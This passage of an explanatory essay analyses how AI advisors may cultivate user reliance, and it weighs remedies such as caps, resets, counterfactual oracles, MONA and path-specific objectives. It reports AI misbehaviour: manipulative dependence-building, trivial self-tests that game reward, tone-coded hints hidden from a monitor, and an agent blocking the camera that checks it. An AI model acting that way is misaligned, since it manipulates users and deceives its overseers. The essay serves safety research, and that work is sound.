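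In the model, no assistant can break the rule about messages. A person follows any message with probability ε, so no message can shift the probabilities by more than ε, which is the limit the rule sets. An assistant with a reliance share of 0.7 satisfies the rule just as one with 0.1 does, because the permitted shift grows with reliance.

The certificate is correct on the first day, but the advisor's messages then change the quantity the team certified. How much they change it depends on the discount factor, which the team didn't check. The table shows the advisor's best policy when reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade, with α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01.

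| Discount factor | Certified share | Cultivating messages | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 229 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 459 | 0.99 |

All four advisors receive the same certificate. In the example with hard and easy tasks, a person's guaranteed value falls by exactly the reliance share, so the final losses range from zero to 99 percent. The certificate alone can't establish an upper limit on the loss below 100 percent. Oberman presents this as a limit on what the certificate can prove, and doesn't claim that the loss is large in every deployment.

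Having someone approve each message doesn't solve the problem, because a message can praise the driver and recommend the usual road. A team could instead measure reliance every month and withdraw the assistant if it rose too high. Oberman's theorem doesn't cover such repeated checks, but they would work much like a cap if the measurements were accurate and the team acted on them.

### A cap on reliance

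A cap keeps the reliance share below a fixed level whatever the advisor says. For example, an app could record how often a driver follows its directions and stop giving them whenever the share reaches 0.2.

Oberman divides what a person can lose into displacement loss and channel loss. Displacement loss occurs when past advice has already worsened the person's situation. Channel loss is what the person can no longer guarantee from that situation onwards. Suppose a driver's future trips are worth 10 in total, and the driver follows advice to give up a parking permit that the city no longer issues. Without the permit, the trips are worth at most 6 even if the driver ignores the assistant, so the displacement loss is 4. If the reliance share is 0.2 and the worst advice would destroy a fifth of the value, the driver can guarantee only 4.8, so the channel loss is 1.2. If the assistant gives good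 advice from then on, Oberman's measure subtracts that 1.2 from the total loss.

A cap bounds the channel loss because it can replace ε in the limit on a person's total loss, ε/(1 − γ)². The resulting bound is informative only if the cap is below 1 − γ, which is 1 percent for an advisor with γ = 0.99.

Displacement loss has no such bound. Suppose the assistant recommends giving up the permit every morning, and the cap holds the reliance share at 5 percent. The chance that the driver still has the permit is about 49 percent after 14 mornings and 1 percent after 90. In Oberman's version of this example, the bad situation is worth nothing and nobody can leave it. Discounted from the first day at γ = 0.9, the expected loss is only about 3.1 out of 10, because most of it comes late. But after 90 rounds, the person will almost certainly have lost everything.

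The cap also leaves the incentive in place if the advisor can send at least one message that cultivates reliance without exceeding the cap. An advisor that would have raised reliance to 0.47 still has a reason to raise it to 0.2.

A strict cap also limits good advice. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, a person got 82 right alone and 94 right when they followed the advisor in the 80 it handled well. If a cap allows them to follow it in only 20 of those 80, they get 85 right, a gain of only a quarter of the possible improvement. The people who enforce a cap may also rely on AI advice, which Oberman acknowledges could weaken the cap across a whole society.

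### Resetting the relationship

A reset returns the reliance share to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. Short enough sessions remove the incentive, because a cultivating message no longer has time to pay for itself. For a session of τ rounds that starts with no reliance, and in which reliance doesn't fade, the limit works out as follows:

1. A cultivating message in the first round loses c and raises reliance by η.
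2. The extra reliance adds αη to approval in each of the remaining τ − 1 rounds. Discounted and added up, this comes to αηγ(1 − γ^(τ−1))/(1 − γ).
3. A message sent later has fewer rounds left and less room to raise reliance. If the first one doesn't pay, none does.
4. Setting the gain equal to c and solving for τ gives the longest session without an incentive:

τ* = 1 + ln(ε̂)/ln(γ)

Here ε̂ is the level at which cultivation would stop if the relationship never ended. With γ = 0.95, η = 0.01, c = 0.1 and α = 1, ε̂ is about 0.474 and τ* is about 15.6, so the best policy in the experiment proposed earlier never cultivates in a 15-round session but does in a 16-round one. The first cultivating message loses 0.1 in both sessions, and gains 0.097 with 15 rounds and 0.102 with 16.

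A developer who doesn't know how patient the advisor is could choose a shorter session. At these rates, even an advisor that valued later rounds as much as the current one would need ten later rounds to recover the 0.1, so no advisor has a reason to cultivate reliance in sessions of 11 rounds or fewer. But the session length that removes the incentive depends heavily on how fast messages build reliance, which nobody has measured for a real assistant, so 15 rounds is not a practical recommendation.

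Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but the calculation requires the person's reliance to return to its starting level. Deleting the assistant's memory doesn't ensure that. The assistant still gains nothing from reliance that carries over to later sessions if training counts only the rewards within one session, but it does gain if the company keeps whichever version drivers return to most.

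A reset doesn't limit reliance within a session. A driver who starts by following 60 percent of the advice can end a 15-round session at about 65 percent if every message cultivates reliance. A reset also doesn't bring back the parking permit, and if it erases everything, the assistant forgets that the driver avoids tunnels.

Neither a cap nor a reset restores skills that people have lost through disuse. A driver whose reliance share returns to zero makes every choice unaided, but those choices may be worse than a year earlier. Oberman's accounting omits this loss because it treats the person's unaided ability as fixed.

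### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Another approach is to make an advisor's reward independent of what people do with its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each question has a small chance of triggering an "erasure", in which an automated system hides the answer, waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before people read its answer.

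The oracle does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. It gains nothing by flattering or persuading the reader, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the same result in terms of cause and effect. The state of the actual world doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

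Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on forecasts of the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The oracle learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts, but its forecasts were wrong whenever people read them. An oracle scored on the forecasts people read would do best to forecast 10.5 for the same company, because the profit would then be 10.5.

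This design makes the oracle less useful. If it forecasts that the ring road will be clear, and thousands of drivers read the forecast and take that road, it may no longer be clear. The oracle can answer only questions that the automated system can score after an erasure, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone then tries the treatment without having read the answer. The user also cannot put the same question to a second oracle during an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Learning is slow too, since with one erasure per hundred questions, it takes about 50,000 questions to get 500 scored answers.

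*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that erases answers only in the world model the system uses for planning. Users never lose an answer, but the quality of the answers depends on that model.

The strongest objection to the counterfactual oracle is that people consult an advisor to act on what they learn, and the oracle only forecasts what would happen without its advice. Such a forecast is least useful when the advice would change the outcome most. For questions whose outcome the answer can't affect, such as tomorrow's weather, the oracle removes the incentive and stays about as useful, but people may still rely on it more as they find its forecasts accurate.

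Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. A navigation assistant that can say only "bridge" or "ring road" cannot flatter its user, but it could still earn trust with good answers and exploit that trust later. A series of answers could be dangerous even if each one is safe, so they require the reward to cover one answer at a time.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted judges

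Training an advisor only on immediate reward would remove its incentive to make people rely on it later, but also its incentive to give advice that helps only later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to preserve the incentive to give such advice. The method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains a system only on the reward for its present action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. An assistant could be rewarded for teaching a driver the route, because the overseer can foresee the benefit. It would get no extra reward if the driver came back every day for a month.

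Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the total reward over a whole task, in three experiments:

- A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate tests that checked whether the code worked.
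- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision, while cash flow was right only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality.
- A simple agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes. MONA taught it to push in one.

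The loan experiment most resembles cultivation, because the model could use its first message to set up a later reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't notice. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

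The method fails if the overseer's judgement depends on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced that judgement with the result of having a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task, the hidden hints returned. A company would make the same mistake if it based its approval of its assistant on whether drivers came back the next month.

MONA can't teach a system useful strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as useful. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move looked like a blunder to experts until the game was over. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose failures developers can still mostly detect and correct.

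The main objection to using MONA for advisors is that it doesn't help with harmful messages that earn immediate approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't solve sycophancy in single replies, and the studies of users suggest that people often like flattery immediately. The system also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current message. In the two-message model, MONA therefore removes the incentive when c is positive but not when c is negative. Krueger and colleagues also found in experiments that choosing among trained versions by their long-term results can bring the incentive back.

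### Leaving reliance out of the reward

Developers might want an advisor to plan ahead without planning to be relied on. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this. Developers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. During training, they calculate the reward as if the system's action had not affected that part.

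In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent's reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to the person's position even though it has no incentive to change it.

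For an advisor, the delicate part could be the person's reliance. In the two-message model with γ at 0.9, α at 1, and c and η at 0.1, the first cultivating message loses 0.1 now and gains 0.9 later, all of it through reliance. If developers calculate later rewards as if the reliance share had developed as it would after a plain answer, the gain becomes 0 and the plain answer is better, however patient the advisor is. The assistant could still plan ahead for other things, such as a month of road trips.

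This goes further than the original proposal. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had simulated, and marked users' interests as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 percent longer. But they did not mark users' loyalty as delicate, because they considered it acceptable for a recommender to earn loyalty through good service.

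The main drawback of marking reliance as delicate is that an honest assistant would lose its reason to earn the trust that makes drivers heed an important warning. Similarly, the robot that moved bottles first so that its partner would later trust it with the glass would no longer have a reason to do that.

The calculation is also difficult because developers need a causal model of how messages affect reliance. They can't estimate effects over several rounds from experiments alone, so they would have to simulate the user or make further assumptions.

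A stronger objection is that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. In the recommender simulation, users' interests drifted even when the recommendations were random. Reliance seems unstable too, since drivers came to rely on satellite navigation that had no incentive to encourage reliance. An assistant trained with this method would have no incentive to cultivate reliance for later gain, but could still increase it by being convenient or by flattering users who rated flattery highly.

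### An advisor that only predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions and has no goals of its own. To keep it from acquiring goals, the paper suggests training it on an objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, or restricting it to counterfactual questions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the design further. Its predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given data and prior assumptions. Its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never choose between candidate predictors based on what happens after people use the predictions. This rules out the first premise of the argument for reliance-seeking, that planning or training selects messages for their effects on outcomes.

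A driver using such a system would have to ask how likely each road is to get them to work by nine, rather than which road to take, and then weigh the answers against the toll and the view. This leaves the choice of goal with the driver but takes more effort. A system that turned the predictions into a recommendation would bring back some of the convenience, but developers would then have to check it for the same incentive.

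*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises an objection that applies to any predictor whose answers people read. When someone acts on a prediction, it affects the outcome it describes. If several predictions would each come true once announced, a predictor scored on what happens can choose among them.

A predictor can have an incentive to build reliance even if it has no preference about which road a driver takes. Suppose it announces that a driver will take the ring road, and the driver treats the announcement as advice. The more often the driver follows such advice, the more often the predictions come true, so a predictor scored on their accuracy benefits from being followed.

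Consequence-invariant training avoids this by not using those scores. It is hard to maintain after release, because a company would have to correct the predictor's mistakes without selecting for the effects of its answers, and could not just keep the version users liked best. An honest predictor can also be wrong because of poor data or bad assumptions, and the design doesn't limit how much people lose by following its wrong predictions.

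### A law against designing for dependence

China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. They forbid providers to make it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

The measures also prohibit two practices that bear on reliance, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026). They bar services from excessively pleasing users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction in ways that damage users' real relationships. They also bar services from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests.

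Providers must also watch for dependence. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that services must remind users after more than two hours of continuous use and show pop-up messages when they detect signs of dependence. Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*, a law firm's summary, adds that providers must submit a safety assessment in cases such as when they launch a new service of this kind or reach a million registered users.

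The ban on making dependence a goal comes closest to removing the incentive, because it applies to what companies aim for. But a company can select for dependence without aiming for it, by keeping the version that retains the most users. The reminders don't change the incentive, and they may not reach many people who rely on advice, such as a driver who follows an assistant for ten minutes every morning and so never sees the two-hour reminder.

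The law also applies only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Hunton lists question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools among the exempt services, provided they don't offer such interaction. The law therefore covers a companion app but not an assistant that only gives directions, even if its developers designed it to make drivers depend on it. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because the same one may plan a route and discuss its user's marriage.
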